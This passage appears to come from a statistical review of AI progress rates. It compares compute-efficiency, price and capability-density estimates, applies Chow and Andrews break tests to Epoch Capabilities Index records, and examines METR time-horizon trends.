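Missing compute estimates also distort the starting points. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.3 on the index but has no public compute estimate, so GPT-4, with a score of 21.5, is the first model in Scher's series for thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20. GPT-4 used far more compute than a score of 5 required, which makes the later fall in compute look steeper. OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but it has no usable estimate either. Missing estimates for efficient later models would make the fall look shallower.

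Errors in the compute estimates don't average out, because the method keeps whichever model appears to have used the least compute. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates around 200x until he found wrong compute figures for two models. The lowest estimate also tends to fall by chance alone as developers release more models.

Higher running costs also offset some of the saving in training compute. Scher compared two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out about seven and a half months later. The newer model did better with an eleventh of the training compute. But it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, and he estimated that it cost more to run.

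### From falling prices to an algorithmic rate

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, included the cost of long answers by measuring what users pay. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price they could find, with prices from April 2024 to late 2025. Their regression was

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

The logit is the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, t is time, and β₂ measures how fast the price falls at a fixed score. The analysis excludes any model that scored lower and had a higher price than an earlier one. At a fixed score, prices fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on OTIS Mock AIME, a mathematics test.

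Prices can fall because companies accept lower profits or because chips get cheaper, neither of which is algorithmic progress. To reduce the effect of profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any hosting company can run, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Prices for these models fell 4.6x a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7x on the mathematics test. To account for cheaper chips, they assumed that hardware costs fall 30% a year and multiplied both rates by 0.7. The adjusted rates were 3.2x (90% interval 1.5x to 6.8x) on GPQA Diamond and 3.3x (1.4x to 7.9x) on the mathematics test. The hardware figure comes from an Epoch AI estimate whose title describes a 30% rise in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 instead would give about 3.5x.

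The choice of models affects the result more than that adjustment does. Including all open-weight models lowers the adjusted rate on GPQA Diamond to 0.85x, which would mean that efficiency got slightly worse. The pace also varies with performance. Among models of all licences, prices fell 31x a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7x a year in the lowest.

The 3x refers to the cost of answering questions and the older 2.83x to the cost of training, so their similarity does not confirm the older figure. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with a third of the parameters takes about a ninth of the training compute, so a 3x saving per answer could correspond to a 9x saving in training. It could also correspond to no saving in training, if the developer trained the smaller model on three times as much text as the larger one. Better serving software also lowers prices without any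 change to the model.

### Capability per parameter

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measures how much capability developers fit into a model of a given size. The researchers trained reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters, then fitted one curve to predict loss on the test answers from model size and another to predict benchmark score from that loss. For any other model, they calculated how many parameters a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would need to get the same score. Dividing that number by the model's actual number of parameters gives its capability density. For example, a 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

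They applied this to 29 open base models (models before instruction tuning) released from February 2023 onwards. Across five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months (12x a year) in the headline result and every 95 days (14x a year) in the detailed fit.

Density counts only parameters, so a developer can raise it by training a small model on more text, even if this saves no compute. Density rose about 30-fold from the first Llama models, which were below 0.1, to the best small models of 2024, which reached about 3. Meta's training data grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama to 15 trillion for Llama 3. If a model needs a thirtieth of the parameters but 11 times as much text, its training compute falls by only 2.8x. At the fitted pace, a 30-fold rise in density takes 15 months, so compute would fall about 2.2x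 a year. This rough calculation combines different models, but it shows that density could grow 14x a year while the compute needed falls no faster than at the old rate.

Xiao and colleagues also report that density grew faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, density doubled every 4.7 months before the release (a growth rate of 0.0048 a day) and every 3.1 months afterwards (0.0073 a day). They attribute the change to greater investment and better open models.

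This is the most direct claim of a speed-up in these studies, but the evidence for it is thin. Xiao and colleagues fitted one line on each side of a date they had chosen in advance, using one benchmark, and gave no interval for the difference in slope. They say most open models before Llama scored too poorly on their benchmarks to be useful. Developers were also moving from very large models to smaller ones trained on more text, which would steepen the density trend even if compute efficiency improved at a constant rate.

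Density doesn't rise for every kind of capability. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested the factual knowledge of 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If density had doubled every 3.5 months, it should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. The paper attributes this to facts taking up space in the parameters and being impossible to compress so, it argues, a model can learn to reason better without growing, but can't learn many more obscure facts.

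### The rates side by side

The first row gives the perplexity regression for comparison.

| Estimate | What it measures | Factor a year | Doubling time | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity regression, 2012–2023 | Training compute for a fixed loss | 2.83x | 8 months | 1.5x–64x |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | Training compute, most capable models | 6x | 4.6 months | 1x–50x |
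| Ho and colleagues, highest b | Training compute, most efficient models | 9x | 3.8 months | 3x–40x |
| Ho and colleagues, k from all models | Training compute, most capable models | 2.7x | 8.4 months | 1.1x–6.5x |
| Ho and colleagues, regression with date | Training compute for a fixed capability | 20x | 2.8 months | 7x–40x |
| Ho and colleagues, direct matching | Catch-up in training compute | 10x | 3.6 months | 2x–400x |
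| Scher, median | Catch-up in training compute | 16x | 3 months | 2.1x–30,000x across thresholds |
| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up in training compute | 57x | 2.1 months | As above |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running cost, adjusted for hardware | 3.2x–3.3x | 7 months | 1.4x–7.9x |
| Xiao and colleagues, five benchmarks | Capability per parameter | 12x–14x | 3.1–3.3 months | None given |
| Xiao and colleagues, MMLU before ChatGPT | Capability per parameter | 5.8x | 4.7 months | None given |
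| Xiao and colleagues, MMLU after ChatGPT | Capability per parameter | 14x | 3.1 months | None given |

### Whether newer models are better prepared for the tests

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that language models that have practised the type of task being tested outscore equally capable models that have not, much as a student who has practised multiple-choice papers will usually outscore an equally knowledgeable student who has never seen one. They distinguish this from cheating, in which the test questions themselves get into the training data. Developers can legitimately use what they know about an evaluation when choosing training data, but doing so makes comparisons between models misleading.

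Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues corrected for differences in preparation by giving older and newer models the same preparation for the task before testing them. Without this step, newer models scored higher on MMLU for the same pre-training compute. With it, their lead disappeared, and old and new models followed the same scaling law. Taken literally, this result means that the newer models were better prepared for the test but had made no progress in pre-training efficiency on it.

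That result shouldn't be extended to all capabilities. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, which improves slowly at a fixed model size. Preparing the older models also gives them some of the better data that the developers of newer models had worked to find. Such data does reduce the compute needed to reach a given MMLU score, but the reduction is misleading when researchers treat the score as a sign of general capability.

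Checking for leaked questions won't remove this effect. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores a sample of web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, then trains a classifier to pick similar documents from the whole collection. Even the top-ranked documents are only moderately similar to the questions, so a search for copied text would miss them. This filtering could reasonably count as either better data selection or training towards the test.

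Ho and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in their own data by comparing capability estimates from benchmarks that leading developers had reported with estimates from benchmarks they hadn't, using only benchmarks created since 2024. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. That is only about a fifth of a year's gain at the frontier, but at a k of 0.168 it corresponds to a factor of two in compute. If the advantage had built up over two years, it would account for 1.4x a year and reduce the 6x estimate to about 4.2x. The comparison would also not detect the effect of any training that helped with both groups of benchmarks, such as practice in answering multiple-choice questions.

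A later method doesn't need a separate training set. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses reinforcement learning at test time to adapt each model to a task before comparing it with others. Model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two mathematics benchmarks, agreed much more closely after this step than before it. This supports the claim that task familiarity distorts benchmark comparisons, but rankings can't show how much of the improvement over time is due to familiarity.

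### How much of the gap is a change of pace

The difference between 2.83x and 6x a year could come entirely from the change in how progress is measured. The perplexity regression left out post-training, while benchmark scores include its effects. If the move to reasoning models was worth about 10x, spreading that gain over the roughly 2.7 years from GPT-4 to late 2025 gives 2.4x a year. Multiplied by an unchanged 2.83x, that would give 6.7x a year. Reasoning training is real progress, but it would have raised the average through one large jump without changing the underlying rate.

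The lower baseline from the retraining experiments gives a similar result. Including data and tokenizers, transformers improved by about 1.9x a year, and reasoning would raise this to about 4.5x. The remaining factor of 1.3 is smaller than the possible effect of training towards the benchmarks. These calculations probably overstate the contribution of reasoning, because they apply the full 10x to an index that also includes tests on which reasoning helps less. The uncertainty in k is larger than that error.

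Most of the further gap, up to 16x or 60x, probably comes from measuring catch-up and from noise in the starting points. Epoch AI's newsletter post covers a longer period by comparing GPT-3 (2020) with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025), which used about the same training compute and did much better on MMLU. The post estimates that this gain corresponds to 2x to 5x a year. That range includes the old rate, but it is based on two models and on a test for which newer models are better prepared.

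None of this rules out a real acceleration. The newsletter post estimates total progress, including post-training, at about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, and suggests it may have sped up recently. An underlying rate of 2x or 5x a year would fit the benchmark studies about equally well, so they can't show whether pre-training progress has slowed, held steady or accelerated since 2020.

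## Testing for a break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

A capability index that covers several years lets a researcher compare growth before and after a date, which most of the benchmark studies do not. Epoch AI did this with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) up to December 2025 and found that the best score rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. To build the index, Epoch AI gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, choosing the values that make an S-shaped curve best fit all the observed scores. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

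### How a break test works

A line that is free to change direction always fits a series at least as well as a line that isn't. A break test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The oldest version, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, compares two sums of squared errors:

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / q] / [RSS₂ / (n − k)]

RSS₁ is the sum for a single line and RSS₂ the sum for the fit with a break. The break adds q coefficients, n is the number of observations, and k is the number of coefficients in the fit with the break. If there is no break, F is usually near 1, and with one extra coefficient and a large sample it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

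The Chow test is valid only if the analyst picks the date without looking at the series. An analyst who tries every date and reports the best one will often find a large F by chance. In 1993, Donald Andrews worked out how large the largest F tends to be when there is no break. The 5% threshold rises from 3.84 to about 9 when one coefficient can change and the search skips the first and last 10% or 15% of the series.

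Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the idea to several breaks. Their method finds the best dates for one break, then for two, and so on. At each step, it tests whether one more break improves the fit by more than chance would. It needs a minimum number of observations between breaks, a serious constraint in a short series.

Information criteria take a different approach and penalise each extra parameter:

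AIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + k · ln n

Here k also counts the break date if the analyst searched for it. The analyst chooses the model with the lower value. These criteria rank models, but they don't control how often an analyst finds a break that isn't there. By a rough calculation for 17 evenly spaced points on a straight trend with independent errors, AIC would select a bent line in up to a third of cases and BIC in up to a sixth.

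### Seventeen record scores

Epoch AI started from 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept only those that set a new record, which left 17. It then fitted a line with one bend:

ECI = a + b · t + c · max(0, t − τ)

The bent line has slope b before the date τ and b + c after it, and its two segments meet at τ. Epoch AI tried 5,000 values of τ between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates and kept the one with the smallest squared error. The table lists the 17 records and the scores that a straight line and the bent line give for each date.

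| Date | Model | ECI | Straight line | Bent line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Dec 2021 | Gopher | 104.0 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| 13 Dec 2021 | GLaM | 109.0 | 108.1 | 110.1 |
| 28 Jan 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 110.0 | 109.5 | 111.1 |
| 15 Mar 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.6 | 110.9 | 112.2 |
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 121.7 | 120.5 |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.6 | 132.2 | 128.5 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.3 | 133.4 | 129.4 |
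| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.3 | 134.4 | 130.9 |
| 24 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 | 134.7 | 131.3 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | 136.4 | 138.0 | 136.0 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 140.9 | 140.1 |
| 9 Apr 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.0 | 144.2 | 144.9 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 146.8 | 144.4 | 145.2 |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | 148.8 | 146.1 | 147.5 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 147.8 | 150.0 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 149.6 | 152.5 |
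| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 150.9 | 154.3 |

The best-fitting date for the break is 8 April 2024. The index rises 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast. A single straight line rises 10.9 points a year and lies well above the records in early 2024.

AIC falls from 48.8 for the straight line to 43.6 for the bent one, and BIC falls from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converts these differences into an evidence ratio of 13.5 and a Bayes factor of 5.7, both in favour of the bend. A Bayes factor of 5.7 usually counts as moderate evidence.

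Epoch AI also resampled the models at random and repeated the fit to see how much the estimates moved. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3x to 3.1x, so the size of the change is uncertain even if the change is real. The interval for the date of the change runs from 17 March 2023, three days after GPT-4's release, to 19 August 2024.

In another check, the bent line scored better than the straight one on AIC in 90% of 2,000 resampled sets of records, and on BIC in about 80%. These rates are probably too high, because a resampled set of 17 contains only about 11 different records on average, and both criteria count each repeat as a separate record.

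### From AIC to an F statistic

Epoch AI didn't publish an F statistic, but its AIC values are enough to calculate one. Removing the penalties of 4 and 8 leaves 44.8 for the straight line and 35.6 for the bent line. The difference is 9.2, so the ratio of the bent line's squared errors to the straight line's is e^(−9.2/17), or 0.58. The bend cuts the sum of squared errors by about 42%, from 237 to 138.

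The bend adds one slope, and the fit has three coefficients once the date is fixed:

F = (237 − 138) / (138 / 14) ≈ 10

If Epoch AI had chosen 8 April 2024 in advance, the 5% threshold for 17 observations would be 4.6, and an F of 10 or more would occur less than 1% of the time without a break. Because Epoch AI searched for the date, the 5% threshold is about 9 and the 1% threshold is above 12. The result is therefore narrowly significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

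Andrews's thresholds assume a large sample and regressors that don't trend, so they are only a rough guide for 17 points on a rising line. An approximation designed for a bent trend line gives a similar answer. If the true trend were straight, with evenly spaced points and independent errors, a search over break dates would produce an F-statistic this large about 4% of the time.

### Weaknesses in the record series

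The errors are not independent, because each record has to beat the one before it. If the index overrates one model, the next true improvement may not register as a record. OpenAI models also set ten of the 17 records, and some of these models are closely related, such as o3 and o3-pro. The series therefore contains less information than 17 independent observations would, so a probability of 4% overstates the evidence for a break.

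The early scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives an interval of 82 to 110 for Gopher and 94 to 127 for Megatron-Turing NLG, compared with 144 to 149 for o3. To include models from before 2023, Epoch AI had to relax its rules and accept some with only three benchmark scores. It advises caution with these models. In the bent-line fit, the first five records account for more than three quarters of the remaining squared error.

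Those early records rose unevenly, so the slope of 8.3 points a year averages a rapid rise and a long plateau. The best score rose 14.6 points in the 14 weeks from Gopher to GPT-3.5, 7.2 in the year to GPT-4, and only 0.8 in the year to Claude 3 Opus. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, no model since GPT-4 has led the index for much more than three months, and the median lead since Claude 3 Opus has been about seven weeks.

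Adding a second bend at GPT-3.5's release in March 2022 cuts the squared error from 138 to 50 and AIC from 43.6 to 30.4, a much larger improvement than the first bend gave. The slopes become 49 points a year before March 2022, 4.9 from then until April 2024, and 16 afterward. The first slope isn't reliable as a trend, because it comes from four poorly measured models over 14 weeks. But the fit suggests that the single-bend estimate of 8 points a year before April 2024 doesn't describe any actual period of steady growth.

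Between Gopher and GPT-4, the best score rose 21.8 points in 15 months, or about 17 points a year, which is slightly faster than the rate after April 2024. The 2024 acceleration could therefore be the end of a pause instead of the start of an unprecedented pace. This is hard to confirm or reject because the early scores have wide margins of error.

Without the models from before 2023, the break remains but its size changes, although Epoch AI says that its conclusions don't change substantially. If the series starts with GPT-4 and the bend stays at 8 April 2024, the slope increases sixfold, from 2.7 to 16.2 points a year, and F rises to about 36. The earlier slope then depends almost entirely on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

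One of the records also has the wrong date. The December analysis gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 in May 2024, but in Epoch AI's later data the May version scores 127.2 and the September version scores 132.7. With the date corrected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is ninth in the table, with a score of 130 in June 2024. The correction strengthens the evidence for Epoch AI's conclusion, raising F from about 10 to about 12, and moves the best date by only a few weeks.

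### A bend or a curve

The December analysis compared the bent line only with a straight one. Epoch AI acknowledges that it didn't try a smooth accelerating curve, and such a curve would mean that progress sped up gradually, with no break at any date. (Its April 2026 report, which covered four measures, compared a wider set of eight curves.)

A quadratic is the simplest smooth alternative. One fitted to the same 17 records rises by 6 points a year at the start and 16 at the end.

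| Fit | Squared error | AIC | BIC | AIC corrected for small samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 237 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| Quadratic curve | 180 | 46.1 | 48.6 | 49.4 |
| Bend in April 2024 | 138 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 49.1 |

The ordinary AIC penalizes complicated models too little when there are few observations, and here there are only 17. The last column applies the standard correction. The bent line still comes first, but it leads the straight line by 1.6 instead of 5.2, and the curve by only 0.3. The records give modest support for some acceleration and almost none for a sudden change over a gradual one.

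### April or September 2024

The estimated date fits poorly with the explanation that reasoning models caused the change. OpenAI released the first of them on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated date and slightly outside its 90% interval.

The method may explain the gap. Epoch AI required its two segments to meet, so the fitted line cannot jump. If reasoning models raised the best score suddenly in September, a joined line would have to steepen before then to reach the new level, and the estimated date would be too early.

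A Chow test can check this, because the release date of o1-mini and o1-preview comes from outside the fit. Separate lines for the nine records before 12 September 2024 and the eight from then on give a squared error of 133:

F = [(237 − 133) / 2] / (133 / 13) ≈ 5.1

The F statistic is 5.1, above the 5% threshold of 3.8. Without a break, an F of 5.1 or higher would occur about 2% of the time. That probability is somewhat too low, since people single out this date partly because they know scores rose afterwards. The lines have slopes of 8.3 and 13.5 points a year, with a jump of 4.7 points between them.

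Two separate lines with a break in September fit these records slightly better than a single line that bends in April, with a squared error of 133 against 138 and the same number of parameters. The fits are too close to show whether the slope changed in April without a jump, or changed by less in September along with a jump.

### Reasoning and non-reasoning models

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a follow-up that split the models by type instead of searching for a break date. It fitted one line to reasoning models and another to non-reasoning models, using only models that had set a record for their type. The 13 reasoning models ran from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the 10 non-reasoning models ran from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The best score rose 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 points a year among non-reasoning models.

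The two lines don't have to meet. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line is at 132.6. The jump of about 4.7 points equals roughly nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate, or four months at the reasoning rate. On this description, the change was a full break, with a jump in level as well as a faster rate.

However, the slope for non-reasoning models is sensitive to where the line starts. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 at the end of February 2024, and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 a year later. Neither had reasoning training, yet the gain of about 11 points is nearly double the fitted rate of 6 points a year. The fitted rate is low because the line starts at GPT-4, which scored almost as much as Claude 3 Opus but came out nearly a year earlier.

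Removing GPT-4, one model out of ten, raises the non-reasoning slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year. The jump in September 2024 is still about 4.9 points, but the later slope of 14 is only 1.3 times the earlier one, instead of more than double. GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals when it came out, so a line that starts there understates how fast developers in general were improving. Without GPT-4, however, the line starts at Claude 3 Opus, just as a plateau ends, and overstates the usual pace.

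Either way, non-reasoning models were already improving quickly in the spring and summer of 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that several models without built-in reasoning also lie on the faster trend in METR's time horizons. Reasoning training can explain the jump in September 2024, but not the gains that non-reasoning models made before then.

The comparison also cannot be extended past February 2025, because Epoch AI classes every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. We therefore cannot tell from these data how fast the best non-reasoning models would have improved since then.

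### Records since December 2025

New releases offer a better test than refitting the same 17 points. The September 2026 follow-up used data up to 1 September and published a 90% prediction band for the next record. For 3 September, the line gives 165.3 and the band runs from 162.0 to 170.8. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that day, and Epoch AI scored it at 167, inside the band and slightly above the line.

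That success was easier than it looks, because any score that beat the previous record, Claude Fable 5's 162.5, would have been above the bottom of the band on that date. Only a score above 170.8 could have failed. A slowdown would have appeared as a long wait for the next record, and nearly three months had passed without one.

The December 2025 fit gives a harder test because model scores had up to nine months to diverge from it. The table extends the three December curves to the dates of the next six records.

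| Date | Model | ECI | Straight line | Quadratic curve | Bend in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 151.5 | 154.9 | 155.3 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 153.2 | 157.5 | 157.7 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 154.0 | 158.8 | 158.9 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 155.5 | 161.1 | 160.9 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 156.9 | 163.4 | 162.9 |
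| 3 Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 159.5 | 167.6 | 166.5 |

The bent line comes within 1.5 points of every record. The straight line is too low each time, by an amount that grows from 3.5 points to 7.5 over the nine months. The non-reasoning line from the follow-up would have reached only about 145 by September 2026. These results are better evidence than the original F statistic that the faster pace was real and lasting, and they don't depend on the choice of a break date.

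GPT-6 Astra's score falls just inside the straight line's 90% prediction interval for September 2026, which extends to about 167.3 because the line fits the early records so badly. Epoch AI also re-estimates all the scores whenever it adds models or benchmarks, so the newer scores aren't on exactly the same scale as the December ones. The scores of recent leading models have mostly shifted by less than a point. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 154.0 to 153.1.

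The quadratic curve predicts the new records about as well as the bent line does, so we still can't tell from nine more months of data whether the change was sudden or gradual. The two forecasts will separate slowly, with the curve reaching about 194 and the bent line about 187 by the end of 2027.

Two later models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also seem consistent with the faster trend. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that they top the index. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates their releases to 9 and 17 November, when the published band runs from about 164 to 174. If they scored above GPT-6 Astra's 167, they would be outside the band only if they exceeded 174.

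### No data from before December 2021

These tests can't show whether progress changed pace around 2020, because the series starts in December 2021. Epoch AI considered going further back but found only two usable models from 2019 and 2020, and left them out to avoid a gap in the data. The standard index doesn't include models from before 2023.

A test for a break in 2020 would need several leading models from before then, with scores on benchmarks also used for later models. Even then, the early scores would probably be at least as uncertain as Gopher's. The ECI can show that the best models improved faster after early 2024 than in the two years before, but it has no rate of improvement from the GPT-2 era to compare with either period. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* also questions whether equal steps on the index's scale represent equal gains in ability.

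## Time horizons, mathematics and other capability series

The ECI is a single index, so the case for an acceleration is stronger if measures built differently show one too. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, a mathematics index, and an index made from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. All except the WeirdML index rose faster than a straight trend from 2023 onwards would predict. Only METR's series includes models from before 2021, and it has just two.

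### Eight curves and a six-month forecast

Epoch AI built its mathematics index by combining results on MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME, FrontierMath and problems from MathArena to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. It used the logarithm of time horizons, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line.

It then fitted eight curves to each measure. Three used straight lines: a single line, a line that could bend at one date, and a pair of unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The other five were smooth curves that steepen over time, ranging from one that accelerates gently to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

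To avoid favouring the more flexible curves, Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation, which tests each curve on data not used to fit it. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured the typical error in its predicted scores for models released over the next six months. It then added one more model to the fitting data and repeated the process until the data ran out.

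Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. In this fit, reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Epoch AI reached similar conclusions with four ways of preparing the data, one of which spreads each gain evenly over the days between records so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress.

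The pair of lines has an advantage over the alternatives because it uses each model's type as well as its date, and a forecaster in June 2024 could not have known that type would matter. The test is also less demanding than the number of forecasts suggests, because fewer than four separate six-month periods fit between June 2024 and April 2026. Epoch AI describes its method for ranking the curves as approximate and not a formal statistical test. The three measures are also not independent, since they cover many of the same models and all lean towards programming and mathematics.

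### Similar curves with different futures

Several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate. Over a few years, a bent line, a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola can all follow nearly the same path. The invented series below start at 0 and reach 12 points at 1.5 years and 36 at 3 years. The bent line rises 8 points a year before the midpoint and 16 afterwards.

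| Year | Bent line | Quadratic | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 1.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2.25 | 24.0 | 22.5 | 21.9 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| 3.5 | 44.0 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 50.4 |
| 5 | 68.0 | 86.7 | 108.9 | 180.0 |

At the dates shown within the first three years, the curves differ by at most 2.4 points, which is less than the uncertainty in most ECI scores. Six months later they are about six points apart. After two years the hyperbola is far above the rest, and it reaches infinity a year after that. A six-month test can therefore reject a straight line without distinguishing a one-time change of slope from growth that keeps accelerating.

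### WeirdML and work that is hard to check

A single straight line fitted WeirdML V2 best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. If so, the 2024 acceleration depends on the kind of task.

The WeirdML series is a counterexample to a universal speed-up, but a weak one, because it contains only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to establish the earlier rate. If that year had five evenly spaced record scores, each with an error of around three points on an ECI-like scale, the 95% interval for the slope would extend about 7 points a year in either direction, as much as the whole acceleration in the ECI. OpenAI's record of pre-training loss also lacks a speed-up in 2024. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*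 reports that the loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then improved from GPT-5.3 onwards.

Programming and mathematics suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers, and developers have targeted both fields. Progress could easily have sped up there without speeding up in fields where judging the result requires a person or months of waiting.

The evidence on other kinds of work mostly concerns levels rather than changes of pace. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) reports that time horizons are fairly similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. At one doubling every 131 days, that gap is a lag of about two years, but it doesn't show whether either field accelerated. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though from different starting points.

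OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports estimated success rates for the company's agents on real research tasks. From March to October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By type of task, success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models.

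Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that horizons on such work grow far more slowly than METR's trend predicts, especially at an 80% success rate. A rough calculation from OpenAI's four percentages partly supports him. If success falls with task length along the kind of curve METR uses, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% estimates deserve little weight because they extrapolate far below the two-hour tasks, but the contrast suggests that the growth rate depends heavily on the success rate required. Since OpenAI's figures start in March 2026, they can't show whether progress on real research sped up in 2024.

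### METR's series back to GPT-2

To measure a time horizon, METR has models attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and estimates how long each task takes a skilled human. It models the chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here h is the horizon, t is the human time for the task, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The estimated horizon is sensitive to small changes in the success rate when β is low. If β is 0.6, for example, a model that succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks still succeeds on about 40% of 24-hour tasks. An error of ten percentage points on long tasks can therefore double or halve the estimate.

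In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The table gives doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR provides them.

| Models included | Older suite | Newer suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

On the newer suite, doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days correspond to growth of about 3.6x, 6.9x and 17x a year. The doubling time shortens as the start date moves later, as we would expect if progress had sped up. But the choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepened the line between them. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty than the old ones.

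The series provides almost no evidence about a break in 2020. In Epoch AI's copy of the original data, only GPT-2 and GPT-3 date from before 2021, with horizons of about 2 and 9 seconds. A break at the start of 2020 would leave one model before it, too few to estimate a slope. A break at the end of the year would leave two, but a line through two points always fits perfectly, so the noise couldn't be estimated.

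Even the direction of any change depends on which date is used for GPT-2. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but didn't release the largest version until that November. With the November date, the horizon doubled every 3.5 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and every 6.5 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which looks like a slowdown. Using the February date raises the first figure to eight months, which looks like a speed-up. The horizon estimates are even more uncertain than the date, with an interval for GPT-2 of 0 to 8 seconds.

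METR also did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, because that would have required substantial changes to the software that lets models use tools. The 196-day figure for the newer suite combines the old estimates for these three models with new estimates for later ones. Any difference between the two periods could therefore come partly from the change of test.

There is better evidence for a change in 2024. Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis found that METR's series sped up by 40% in October 2024, six months after the estimated bend in the ECI and close to the release of the first reasoning models.

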